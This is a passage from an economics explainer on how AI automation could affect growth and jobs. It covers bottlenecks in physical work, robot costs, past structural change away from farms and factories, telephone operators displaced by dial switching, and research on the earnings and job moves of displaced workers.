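(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

With a score above one, growth keeps accelerating without limit. The first simulation, the slow scenario, scores 0.95, so a slightly higher automation rate would push it over the threshold. The second scores 2.06. Even above the threshold, the explosion can still be far off. In the January slides, the main case scored 1.40, and infinite income was still about 178 years away.

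Neither simulation separates physical work from knowledge work. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for several decades include physical ones, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, but also negotiating a delicate business deal. The simulations therefore cover any work that machines cannot yet do, and whether that work will be physical is a separate judgement about AI and robots.

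### Redesigning production around cheap intelligence

An elasticity estimated from past data may be too low for the future, because it partly reflects how much time firms had to change their methods. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, capital replaces labour more readily when firms can change which tasks machines do than when the division of tasks is fixed.

Suppose AI makes building plans almost free. In the first year, a builder orders a few more versions of each plan and needs as many bricklayers as before. Over ten years, the builder might use AI to redesign houses as factory-made sections that take half as many hours to make and assemble. Fifty workers could then build 100 houses instead of 50. Cheap knowledge work would have replaced some physical work, but an economist who looked only at the first year would have found almost no substitution.

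Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper for assuming that new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Real inventors can concentrate on whichever tasks are holding production back, and they have a strong financial reason to do so. In the 100-worker economy where nobody changes jobs, for example, a tenfold gain in knowledge work leaves physical output with 91 per cent of all income, so a one per cent improvement in physical productivity is worth ten times as much as the same improvement in knowledge productivity.

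Coey also objects that the model treats AI as ordinary capital. AI systems that can do a software engineer's job might be better described as digital workers, whose number grows with investment instead of with the population. AI could also make research more productive, which a model fitted to decades of past data would miss. And it could help people do the remaining tasks faster instead of replacing them, as when a technician gets instant advice on a fault. The model excludes this because it assumes that a person and a machine never work on the same task together.

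Economists who expect lasting bottlenecks can reasonably reply to the first of these points that inventors have always had a reason to work on whatever was scarce, yet some kinds of work have hardly changed. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, notes that cooks, waiters and dishwashers have become only slightly more productive over many decades. (This Jones is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones who wrote with Tonetti.) Directed research will remove the bottleneck only if AI makes it much more effective than it has been.

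Benjamin Jones also points out that removing one of the many bottlenecks exposes the next. Machines have reduced the price of corn at the farm to about 10 cents a pound, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops. Even free corn would make the chips only 2.5 per cent cheaper. Charles Jones likewise argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts this reasoning and also predicts that AI itself will keep improving very rapidly.

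Some academic work also supports the argument that AI is about to break with the past. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the effect of new ideas becoming harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity, the point where the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years.

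Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent this result if machines take over further tasks fast enough. Whether they will is the main dispute. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, machines at first take over only 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Körding and Marinescu report that manufacturing construction projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months to complete on average. If each project needed the products of the one before, fewer than three could be completed in six years. Software research could speed up well before factories did.

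### When robots could replace physical workers

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks the elasticity limits growth only while people have to do the scarce tasks, and so is the wrong thing to argue about. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour by about 2030. He argues that their software can now learn roughly as well as people do, so they mostly need more training and ordinary hardware engineering. He expects later bottlenecks to involve energy and similar limits. Physical output could then remain scarce without creating jobs for former analysts.

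McCluskey is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would mostly miss a recent change. He supports his date with benchmarks in which AI quickly matched or beat people at cognitive tasks, and he claims that the pattern will extend to physical ones. But those benchmarks measure knowledge work, so he needs separate evidence for physical work. He cites two papers on robot control, *ALOHA Unleashed* and *π0*, as signs that better software can make up for the limits of robots' hardware.

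Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This result supports McCluskey's view that progress in general-purpose AI carries over to robots, although the model often failed and did not have to control a real machine.

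A robot that succeeds 96 per cent of the time may still need close supervision. Suppose it handles 60 parts an hour and fails with 4 per cent of them, and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure. It then needs 12 minutes of human help every hour, so one person can look after five robots. At 99.9 per cent success, one person could look after 200. A small gain in reliability can therefore save far more labour than the first successful demonstration did.

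The cost of robots is a separate obstacle to automating physical work. Kording and Marinescu cite an investment firm's figures showing that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. The figures date from 2021, so those for later years are forecasts. They imply a fall of about 5 per cent a year, which would halve the price every 13 years, but the decline was slowing.

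A robot's purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of an hour's work. A $100,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for five years costs $5 an hour, before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it runs for only 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, it costs $20 for each hour of human work it replaces. A robot that can do a task may therefore be too expensive to use, especially where wages are low.

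Firms would also need millions of robots. Amazon had deployed a million by 2025, but they were specialised warehouse machines, not humanoids that could do any job. Kording and Marinescu estimate that about 30 per cent of US workers, or nearly 50 million people, have physical jobs. Replacing a tenth of them would take almost five million robots, even if each did as much as one person. If firms had 10,000 robots this capable and doubled the number every year, it would take them about nine years to reach five million.

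The doubling could be faster if robots helped build robots, but factories would still need motors, metals and electricity. On these numbers, physical work will probably remain a bottleneck into the early 2030s, even if a capable general-purpose robot appears before then. Forecasts for later decades are much less certain because they depend on elasticities that nobody has measured and on how quickly robots become cheap and reliable.

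Robots will probably replace people first in factories and warehouses, where engineers can arrange the space around the machine. Repairs in old houses are harder to automate, since the wiring may be different behind every wall. Former analysts could therefore still find work in home repair years after jobs packing car parts have gone.

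## Where workers went when farms and factories needed fewer of them

Over the past century, workers mainly moved out of farms and factories and into services, so an analyst who takes up home repair would be going against that movement. Farming's share of US jobs had fallen to 2 per cent by 2000, though farm output did not fall. Jones and Tonetti report that total factor productivity on American farms grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2021. At that rate, the same labour and equipment produced about ten times as much by the end of the period. This gain is about as large as the one in the imaginary office, but it took seventy years, and people had no use for ten times as much food.

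When a poor country starts to grow, industry's share of the economy first rises as farming's falls, and then declines too. Garcia-Santana, Pijoan-Mas and Villacorta attribute half of this rise and fall to investment. A country needs a lot of steel and machinery while it is building its first power stations and railways, and less afterwards.

Manufacturing and mining's share of US employment fell by 30.8 percentage points between 1948 and 2020, according to *Capital Embodied Structural Change* (Caunedo and Keller, 2023). Farming, which had already lost most of its workers, fell by another 4.1 points, and services rose by 34.9. These shares exclude government, construction and real estate.

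Other rich countries went through the same change. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) used data on 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007.

| Sector | Jobs, per cent a year | Total factor productivity, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Mining, utilities and construction | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Shops, hotels, property and personal services | +1.7 | +0.2 |
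| Education and health | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Telecoms, finance and business services | +3.3 | 0.0 |

Over 37 years, manufacturing lost about a quarter of its jobs, while its total factor productivity more than doubled. Even without new equipment, factory output would have risen by at least three-quarters. In most services, measured productivity hardly changed, so producing more took more workers.

### Baumol's effect and Engel's effect

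Baumol's effect explains part of this movement. Factories became more productive while schools and hospitals did not, so teaching and care became more expensive relative to goods. People kept paying for teaching and care, so schools and hospitals kept hiring.

In Ngai and Pissarides's model, if people keep treating different sectors' products as poor substitutes, workers who make things for consumers gradually move to the sector with the slowest productivity growth, until nearly all of them work there. Sectors that make equipment and materials keep some workers because other firms still buy from them. *Balanced Growth with Structural Change* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) reports evidence consistent with the model in American and British data.

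Engel's effect comes from rising incomes. The German statistician Ernst Engel observed in the nineteenth century that richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food. Suppose workers in every industry become twice as productive, so relative prices stay the same. A family whose income rises from $20,000 to $40,000 might raise its spending on food from $8,000 to $10,000. Food's share of spending falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and the share of workers needed on farms falls too. The same can happen to manufactured goods once families own enough clothes and appliances.

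Baumol's effect alone cannot explain the figures for the 19 countries. In Ngai and Pissarides' model, job growth in education and health can exceed job growth in factories by no more than the gap in productivity growth, even if people buy manufactured goods and these services in fixed proportions. The gap in productivity growth was 2.4 percentage points a year, but the gap in job growth was 3.4. Engel's effect could account for the rest, since richer people want more schooling and medical care. Ageing populations and imports of manufactured goods could also account for it.

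The two effects are hard to separate in practice. Caunedo and Keller set the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of farming, manufacturing and services at 0.01, which means the three are combined in almost fixed proportions. Earlier research found that such a low value fits the long-run data best in models without Engel's effect, so the value may partly reflect that effect. It is also a poor estimate of the elasticity between knowledge and physical output, because all three sectors use both kinds of work.

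### How much better machines explain

Productivity can rise because machines improve or because people become more skilled and use better methods. Caunedo and Keller try to separate the two. They measure improvement in machines by the fall in the price of new equipment relative to consumer goods, after adjusting for quality. This relative price fell by 1.5 per cent a year for the mix of equipment that farms bought. It fell by more than 4 per cent a year for services, because service firms bought more of the fastest-improving kinds of equipment.

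They then simulated the US economy twice, first with all the differences in productivity growth between sectors and then with only the differences that came from better machines.

| Change in share of US employment, 1948–2020 | Farming | Manufacturing and mining | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | −4.1 points | −30.8 | +34.9 |
| Full model | −4.6 | −20.2 | +24.7 |
| Better machines only | −4.9 | −4.6 | +9.6 |

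Better machines account for all of the movement out of farming but only 27 per cent of the movement into services. Although farm equipment improved the most slowly, it had this effect because farms already relied heavily on machines in 1948 and could replace workers with them more readily than other firms could. Caunedo and Keller estimate the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers at 1.23 in farming, compared with 0.84 in manufacturing and 0.74 in services. Alvarez-Cuadrado and colleagues also conclude that such differences contributed a lot to the move out of American farming.

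The estimates are preliminary and sensitive to the assumptions. If cheaper machines do not change how firms divide their spending between machines and workers, the farming figure falls from 100 to about 60 per cent and the services figure rises to 38 per cent. In conference slides, Caunedo (2023) gave ranges of 35 to 90 per cent for farming and 10 to 25 per cent for services.

In every version of the model, most of the growth of services comes from other causes. The main one is that workers' own productivity grew by 4 per cent a year in manufacturing, twice as fast as in services. Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi, in *Sectoral Technology and Structural Transformation*, likewise find that such differences were the dominant force in the United States after the war.

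### Why people left the land

Workers sometimes left farms before the farms mechanised. Caunedo, Felix and Manysheva (2025), in *The Origins of Structural Transformation*, studied what happened in Brazil between 1986 and 2017 when large firms outside farming arrived in an area. Local wages rose and stayed higher, people left farm work, and the remaining farms merged and bought machinery. These workers left because they were offered better jobs, but an analyst whom AI displaces may have no such offer.

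Much of the movement also took place between generations. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo find in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* that new generations entering work accounted for nearly half of the worldwide fall in farm employment in the twentieth century. They attribute this to the newcomers' greater skills. A farmer could stay on the farm for life while the children trained for something else. If AI transforms office work within five years, more of the shift will have to come from people changing occupations in mid-career.

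Some people who left farming did not take another job. In *Structural Change and Jobless Development*, Ohnsorge, Rogerson and colleagues found that as the share of people working on farms fell in 48 mostly developing economies between 1990 and 2018, the share with any work also fell substantially. This is not necessarily a hardship, because families close to subsistence need everyone to work, while richer ones can afford to keep a teenager in school or let a grandparent stop. But a count of new service jobs can overstate how many former farm workers found new work.

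### Jobs lost in one industry and gained in others

Autor and Salomons studied 28 industries outside farming to find out whether the jobs that disappear from an industry as it becomes more productive reappear elsewhere. Employment is part of the productivity calculation, which could create a false link between the two. Autor and Salomons therefore measured technical progress in each industry by the productivity growth of the same industry in other countries.

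When productivity in an industry rose by one per cent, its output rose by about half a per cent and its employment fell by about 0.4 per cent, relative to other industries. In Bessen's formula, these figures imply a price elasticity of demand of roughly a half. Autor and Salomons then added the effects on the rest of the economy.

| Where productivity growth changed employment | Change in total employment, per cent a year |
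|---|---|
| The industry that became more productive | −0.22 |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35 |
| Industries that sell to it | +0.05 |
| All industries, through higher incomes | +0.30 |
| Net effect | +0.48 |

Over 37 years, the direct losses come to about 8 per cent of employment and the net gain to almost 20 per cent. Telecoms, wholesale trade, finance and transport helped create many jobs among their customers, because so many other industries use them. AI could have a similar effect, since other businesses buy much of the programming, accounting and legal work that it speeds up. But in the period Autor and Salomons studied, measured productivity fell in the group of industries that includes computing and other business services, and this reduced employment elsewhere.

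Workers' share of income did not recover in the same way. Autor and Salomons estimate that productivity growth lowered it by about six percentage points over the whole period, from an initial average of about 67 per cent. Most of that loss occurred within the industries that became more productive, and gains elsewhere did not offset it.

The net gain in jobs is less certain than it looks in the table. In a comment published with Autor and Salomons' paper, the economist Richard Rogerson argued that their method cannot isolate the effect of technology on a whole country. Productivity growth may coincide with other changes, such as growing trade, that affect each country and industry differently. The method also leaves out how much people want to work. Higher productivity raises wages, which encourages people to work more but also lets them afford more leisure. In a simple version of Baumol's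 economy where these two effects cancel out, total employment stays the same regardless of productivity.

Another commentator, John Haltiwanger, pointed out that 45 per cent of the US industries had falling productivity over the long run, which is hard to explain if the figures measure technical progress. The evidence for job losses within industries is stronger, since the result held when Autor and Salomons changed the weights, the time periods and their treatment of negative productivity growth. But Haltiwanger cited one US study that found employment gains in the industries that became more productive.

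### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Studies of industrial robots avoid some of these problems by looking at a single technology and comparing places. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from the advances in robotics in each industry and how many local people worked in it. A town with several car plants was therefore far more exposed than one with insurance offices.

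Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* reports a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. MIT Sloan gives a total of about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.3 per cent of US employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the areas most exposed to robots had followed the same trends as others before 1990, so an earlier decline does not explain the result. Chinese imports do not explain it either, because they mostly affected different places.

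Dauth and colleagues applied the same approach to Germany. Robots there moved workers between jobs but had no net effect on employment or wages, according to Autor and Salomons's summary of the findings. New jobs in services made up for those lost in factories. Researchers who used the approach for the whole European Union found job losses, as in the United States, but did not confirm the fall in wages seen there.

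Several differences between the two countries could explain this. German employees have more say in how firms introduce new machines, which may encourage firms to retrain people or wait for them to retire. German factories also export much of what they make, so lower costs can bring in foreign customers whose money supports local shops and services. Some robots may have filled jobs that Germany's ageing workforce had left empty. A comparison of two countries cannot show which difference mattered most.

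Comparing regions also cannot, by itself, show how robots affect employment in a whole country. Suppose two towns have 1,000 jobs each. Robots replace 30 workers in the first town and make goods cheaper. People in both towns then have more to spend, which creates 20 jobs in each. The first town now has 990 jobs and the second has 1,020. A researcher who compares them will conclude that robots eliminated 30 jobs, although total employment rose by 10.

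Comparing towns can also understate the jobs lost to robots. If a factory with robots takes customers from a rival in another town, its own town might lose 10 jobs and the rival's town 40. The comparison then makes robots look good for employment, although the country has lost 50 jobs. People who move to another region to find work distort the result further.

Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore needed a model of trade between zones to turn their local results into a national estimate. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an early draft, gives a local loss of 5.6 workers per robot. The later national estimate is lower, at 3.3, partly because buyers in other zones also benefit from cheaper goods. This estimate depends on the model as well as the data, as would any national estimate based on comparing cities with more and less AI.

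### When knowledge work becomes more productive instead

AI could reverse Baumol's effect, so that it draws people into physical work, but Engel's effect would remain. As people get richer, they will probably still spend little of the extra money on food and furniture. Former office workers would therefore be more likely to find work in hospitals, schools and restaurants than on farms or in factories, where machines are also still improving.

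This shift may have begun before AI had much effect. Caunedo and Keller note that services now have the fastest-improving equipment, and that recent official estimates suggest productivity growth in services may be overtaking that in manufacturing. They expect this to matter more as services rely more on machines.

Machines have rarely pushed large numbers of people from desk jobs into physical work. Even when telephone exchanges were automated, many young women could still find other clerical jobs. Accounting software is a closer comparison with AI because it took over calculation and record-keeping. In 2017, Frey and Osborne put the probability that computers could take over accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at 97 per cent or more. But according to the National Academies, US employment in this work doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024, growing more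 than twice as fast as total employment.

That figure appears to cover firms that sell accounting services, so some of the growth may have come from companies that closed their own accounts departments and hired outside firms. Autor and Thompson counted accounting clerks regardless of employer and found that their number fell by half a million between 1980 and 2018. Software reduced clerical work while accountants' work grew, but this is little evidence of whether a displaced clerk could become a plumber.

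Education and health provide the best evidence on how fast in-person work can absorb people. Employment in those sectors grew by 2.6 per cent a year in the 19 countries Autor and Salomons studied. In the 100-worker economy with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold gain in knowledge work raised the number of physical workers from 50 to 76. At 2.6 per cent a year, that increase would take about 16 years.

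## What happens to the workers who are displaced

Over sixteen years, many people who lost office jobs could retire, and others who never held an office job could fill the new physical jobs. Total employment can therefore recover even if the workers AI displaced do not. Researchers have to follow individuals for years to learn what happened to them, which is much harder than counting jobs.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

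In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to American telephone operators when their work was automated. In 1920 about 2 per cent of employed women in the US connected calls by hand, and nearly all of them were young, white and American-born. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began to replace its switchboards with dial telephones and mechanical switches. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took only a few minutes and eliminated most of the local operators' work.

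Similar cities switched to dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare women in cities with and without dial, after adjusting for the fact that bigger cities tended to switch first. They dated the changes from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Their main sample has 2,845 cities, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

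After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. But young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as those in other cities. They did different work, as the table shows for white, American-born women aged 16 to 25.

| Occupation | Change in share of working women, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
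| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauticians | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

Women in their early twenties often became typists or secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

The women who already worked as operators were harder to trace, because most of them married and changed their surnames between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They followed about 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with working women of similar age, race and marital status from the same neighbourhoods. They checked how the gap between the two groups differed in cities that had adopted dial.

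| Outcome ten years later | Effect of dial on existing operators |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely |
| Working at all | 4 points less likely |
| Working at all, if over 25 at the start | About 7 points less likely |
| In the same occupation and industry, if working | 11 points less likely |
| Typical pay in their occupation, if working | About 5 per cent lower |

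These effects look modest partly because many women of that time left paid work anyway. Among the women over 25, only 57 per cent were still working ten years later, so a fall of seven points is about one job in eight. The pay figure is based on typical earnings in each occupation, so it does not reflect cases where a woman earned less than her colleagues.

Comparing workers' jobs ten years apart also misses any unemployment in between. A 1933 government report described 78 telephone operators a year after they were displaced. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, another 33 had found work elsewhere, and 27 had not found work. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

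AT&T talked of retraining telephone operators, but few moved to other jobs in the industry, according to Feigenbaum's Broadstreet summary, *Adjusting to Automation*. In 1925 an Indianapolis newspaper joked that readers need not worry about the city's 250 operators, since 25 of them would soon be married. Feigenbaum and Gross found little evidence that losing the work led operators to marry. Some older operators moved to another city.

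The recovery for younger women also depended on the local economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial telephones. The recovery depended, too, on other office work being available. Employers in the 1920s and 1930s wanted more typists, whereas a language model that displaces an analyst can also do much of the work in the nearest alternative jobs.

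### Earnings after a layoff

Economists know more about mass layoffs, in which a firm closes or dismisses a large part of its staff, than about the loss of whole occupations. Mass layoffs affect good and bad workers alike, so researchers can compare people who lost their jobs with similar people who kept theirs, and treat the gap in later earnings as the cost of the layoff.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research on how much workers' earnings fall after displacement. Several of the studies it cites, including Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), show that the losses can last for more than a decade. Kletzer and Fairlie (2003) estimated the loss for young American men at 18.3 per cent of earnings at first and 9.1 per cent after five years. If the loss shrank steadily between those two figures, someone who would have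 earned $60,000 a year would lose about $41,000 over the five years. Older workers do worse, with lasting losses of 10 to 18 per cent.

A more recent study, by Neffke and colleagues (2024), found that displaced workers' later earnings depended heavily on their next job. People who moved to more skilled work caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, but those who moved to less skilled work never did. A displaced analyst may therefore recover financially by retraining as a nurse, but probably not by taking a job in a café.

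Studies disagree about whether education protects displaced workers. Braga (2018) found that graduates' wages fell by 20 per cent after displacement, compared with 3 per cent for people who had not finished high school, because graduates had more training that was useful only at their old firm. Athey and colleagues (2024) found smaller losses among better-educated workers in Sweden.

Losses are larger when the economy is weak, since more people compete for fewer openings. Jacobson and colleagues found larger losses in regions where employment was growing slowly. Someone whose savings are running out may have to accept the first offer, and if that job demands less skill than the old one, the loss can outlast the recession. Savings allow a longer search, but Manning and Aguirre report that having savings does little to raise pay in the next job.

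People also tend to lose more when their whole occupation is shrinking. A nurse whose hospital closes can do the same work at another hospital, and big cities make such moves easier because they have more employers. A telephone operator in 1930 had skills that fewer employers wanted each year. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016) measured how well workers' skills carried over to other occupations, and found that workers who scored ten points higher had earnings losses 1 to 4 per cent smaller.

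### Between an office job and a physical one

The example with 100 workers assumed that 26 people could move from knowledge work to physical work and be as productive as those already doing it. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates how hard such moves would be in practice. In its main projection for the next ten years, automation removes work equivalent to about 36 million US jobs, while growth creates demand for more than 40 million. Most of the change happens within occupations, but about 11 million people, or 7 per cent of employees, may have to change occupation.

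Ramírez and colleagues then sort the possible moves by how much retraining they need, what they pay and which credentials the law requires. Only one worker in seven, or about 1.6 million people, has a direct route to a growing occupation, with little retraining and no loss of income. Almost half have an "unpaved" route, on which they would have to close large skill gaps, accept lower pay or earn extra credentials.

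These are projections from a model, as McKinsey states, not measurements of actual job moves. The total of 11 million could be from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate. It includes drivers and shop staff as well as office workers, and some of the growing jobs are in management, so the one-in-seven figure is not an estimate of how many analysts could become electricians.

Credentials are the most common obstacle in McKinsey's model, since about 85 per cent of growing jobs require them. Some are required by law, such as a nurse's licence, and only a government can relax those requirements. Others are preferences that employers could drop if they were short of staff.

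Training also takes time and money. Suppose a displaced clerk can earn $20 an hour in a shop, or train as an electrician for four years at $15 an hour and then earn $35. At 2,000 hours a year, training costs $40,000 in lost pay and then brings in an extra $30,000 a year, so the clerk comes out ahead a little more than five years after starting. That is a good investment for a 30-year-old, but a 60-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would lose money.

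Farber (2017) found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Older people who lose their jobs are also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation.

Pay is an obstacle to changing occupation for some office workers but not others. McKinsey projects that about 60 per cent of job growth will be in the best-paid two-fifths of the labour market, while more than 70 per cent of the decline will be in the worst-paid two-fifths. A receptionist who qualified as a nurse would probably earn more, but a well-paid analyst who became a junior electrician would probably earn less for years and might prefer to keep looking for another office job.

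Where people live matters more for physical jobs than for jobs that can be done remotely. Most of the new work in health care and construction has to be done on site, as Gioino (2026) notes in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*. An analyst who works from a small town for a company in New York would need to live within reach of a hospital or building site to take one of these jobs. Moving is expensive, and a partner may have to give up their job. The Swedish study by Athey and colleagues found that displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings than otherwise similar workers elsewhere.

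Poor health can rule out some jobs. Someone with a bad back can write reports but may not be able to lift patients or carry plasterboard. Losing a job can also make people ill. Gallo and colleagues (2006) found lasting symptoms of depression among older Americans who lost their jobs and had below-median wealth, and other studies have found higher death rates among displaced workers.

Some workers face greater obstacles than others. *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* (Gioino, 2026) reports McKinsey's projection that Black and Latino workers will be more likely to need a new career by 2035, and that fewer of them have a clear route to one.

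Even a healthy 30-year-old with savings needs someone to offer them an apprenticeship. Apprentices learn partly on the job, so a trade can train only as many people as its experienced workers can supervise. If every ten electricians can train one apprentice at a time and training takes four years, newcomers can add only about 2.5 per cent a year to the trade, before subtracting retirements. Higher pay would attract more applicants but could not quickly increase the number of experienced workers available to train them.

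Some people are already changing their career plans. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026), an article from the education news site the Hechinger Report, describes Keon Davis, who studied marketing and watched ChatGPT do much of the work he had done as an intern. A few months before graduating in 2024, Davis signed up to teach instead, and he now teaches third grade in New York. Because he had not started an office career, he gave up much less by switching than a marketing manager of 50 would.

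Teachers of Tomorrow, a programme that trains people from other careers, received 30 per cent more applications in 2026 than in 2025. Its chief executive told Yoder that many newcomers had feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. The number of people aged 24 or under in registered apprenticeships rose by 20 per cent between 2022 and 2024. But hardly any research measures how many people have retrained because of AI, and the application figures do not show how many applicants finished the training or found a job.

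### Which workers move, and where they go

*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) studies the job moves Americans made between 2018 and 2024, using a government survey that asks people about their current job and their main job in the previous year. It concentrates on occupations with high AI exposure and classes occupations as growing, stable or declining according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections.

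The main result is that workers who leave a declining occupation are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. This ratio is adjusted, and the unadjusted figures are much less extreme, so it does not mean that about five in six of these workers end up in another declining occupation.

| Type of occupation left | Moved to declining | Moved to stable | Moved to growing |
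|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38 per cent | 34 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Stable | 23 per cent | 47 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Growing | 18 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |

Song and colleagues' statistical model compares people who left declining occupations with people who left stable ones. Those from declining occupations had 2.44 times the odds of entering another declining occupation rather than a stable one, but only 0.47 times the odds of entering a growing occupation rather than a stable one. Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives the 5.2.

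The same calculation with the percentages in the table gives about 1.7. The rest of the difference arises because the model adjusts for the size of each occupation and for workers' characteristics, and because its published odds are for 2024. In the raw data, people who left declining occupations moved into growing ones almost as often as people who left stable occupations did. They moved into other declining occupations much more often, and into stable ones less often.

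Pay does seem to depend on whether the new occupation is growing or declining. In the model, a white worker aged 35 to 56 with only a high-school diploma who leaves a declining occupation has a 43 per cent chance of moving to better-paid work if the new occupation is growing, and a 30 per cent chance if it is also declining. "Better-paid" here means that typical earnings are at least 5 per cent higher in the new occupation than in the old one, whatever the worker actually earns.

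The study can show where people went, but not whether AI caused the move. Official projections of decline reflect trade, changing tastes and older technology as well as AI, and the survey answers do not separate people who were dismissed from those who chose to leave. The study follows people from one job to another, so it leaves out anyone who stopped working. It also doesn't separate physical from knowledge work. Information security analysis is a growing occupation too, so a clerk who moved into it would count as a success despite staying in knowledge work.

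Manning and Aguirre study how well workers could cope with losing a job, whether or not they ever lose one. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96 per cent of US workers, on how much accessible savings workers have, how well their skills fit other occupations, how densely populated their local labour markets are, and how many of them are 55 or older. They call the result adaptive capacity and rank it from 0 to 100.

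Of the 37.1 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, the number would be about 18.5 million. Of the rest, 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of all workers in the study, are in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity, and 4.5 million fall in between.

| Highly exposed occupation | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
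|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 97 | 79,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 30 | 965,000 |
| General office clerks | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 14 | 1.7 million |

The ten analysts in the imaginary office would therefore be among the best placed, and their secretary among the worst. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' results, since many of the exposed occupations officially projected to shrink are clerical, such as typists, order clerks and legal secretaries.

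A high score means that workers have more resources than most, but they could still lose a lot. If Braga is right about graduates, a well-placed analyst could lose a larger share of pay than a badly placed clerk, yet be better able to bear the loss. The scores are averages, so even an analyst with large debts counts as well placed.

The measure of skills has a more serious weakness when a technology affects many occupations at once. An analyst's skills may suit marketing, finance and management, but that helps little if AI reduces hiring in all three. Manning and Aguirre give more weight to occupations that the government expects to grow, which helps only if those forecasts account for AI. They acknowledge that their scores could be misleading if AI made whole sets of skills redundant.

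### Pay in the occupations that take people in

People who never lose a job to AI can still be affected when displaced workers enter their occupation. Employers who already have all the staff they want at the current wage will usually hire more only if pay falls. How far it falls depends on the wage elasticity of labour demand, η, which is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by one per cent. For small changes,

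change in pay ≈ (growth in demand − growth in number of workers) ÷ η

where growth in demand means the extra workers employers would want at the old wage. Suppose ten former clerks join 100 childcare workers in a town where demand has not changed. Pay falls by about 5 per cent if η is 2, by 9 per cent if it is 1 and by 17 per cent if it is 0.5. If parents want 10 per cent more childcare at the same time, pay does not have to fall at all. If a minimum wage or a union agreement stops pay from falling, some of the ten will not find work.

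An inflow of workers can also make pay rise by less without cutting it. In the 100-worker economy, physical workers' pay still rose when 26 people joined them, but by less than it would have otherwise.

Licensing affects which occupations displaced workers enter. If displaced clerks cannot quickly become nurses or electricians, more of them will look for work in childcare, restaurants and shops, where they can start sooner. The barriers that protect pay in licensed trades may therefore lower it in occupations that already pay less. Manning and Aguirre make a similar point about childcare, which has low AI exposure but could change a lot if many clerical workers moved into it.

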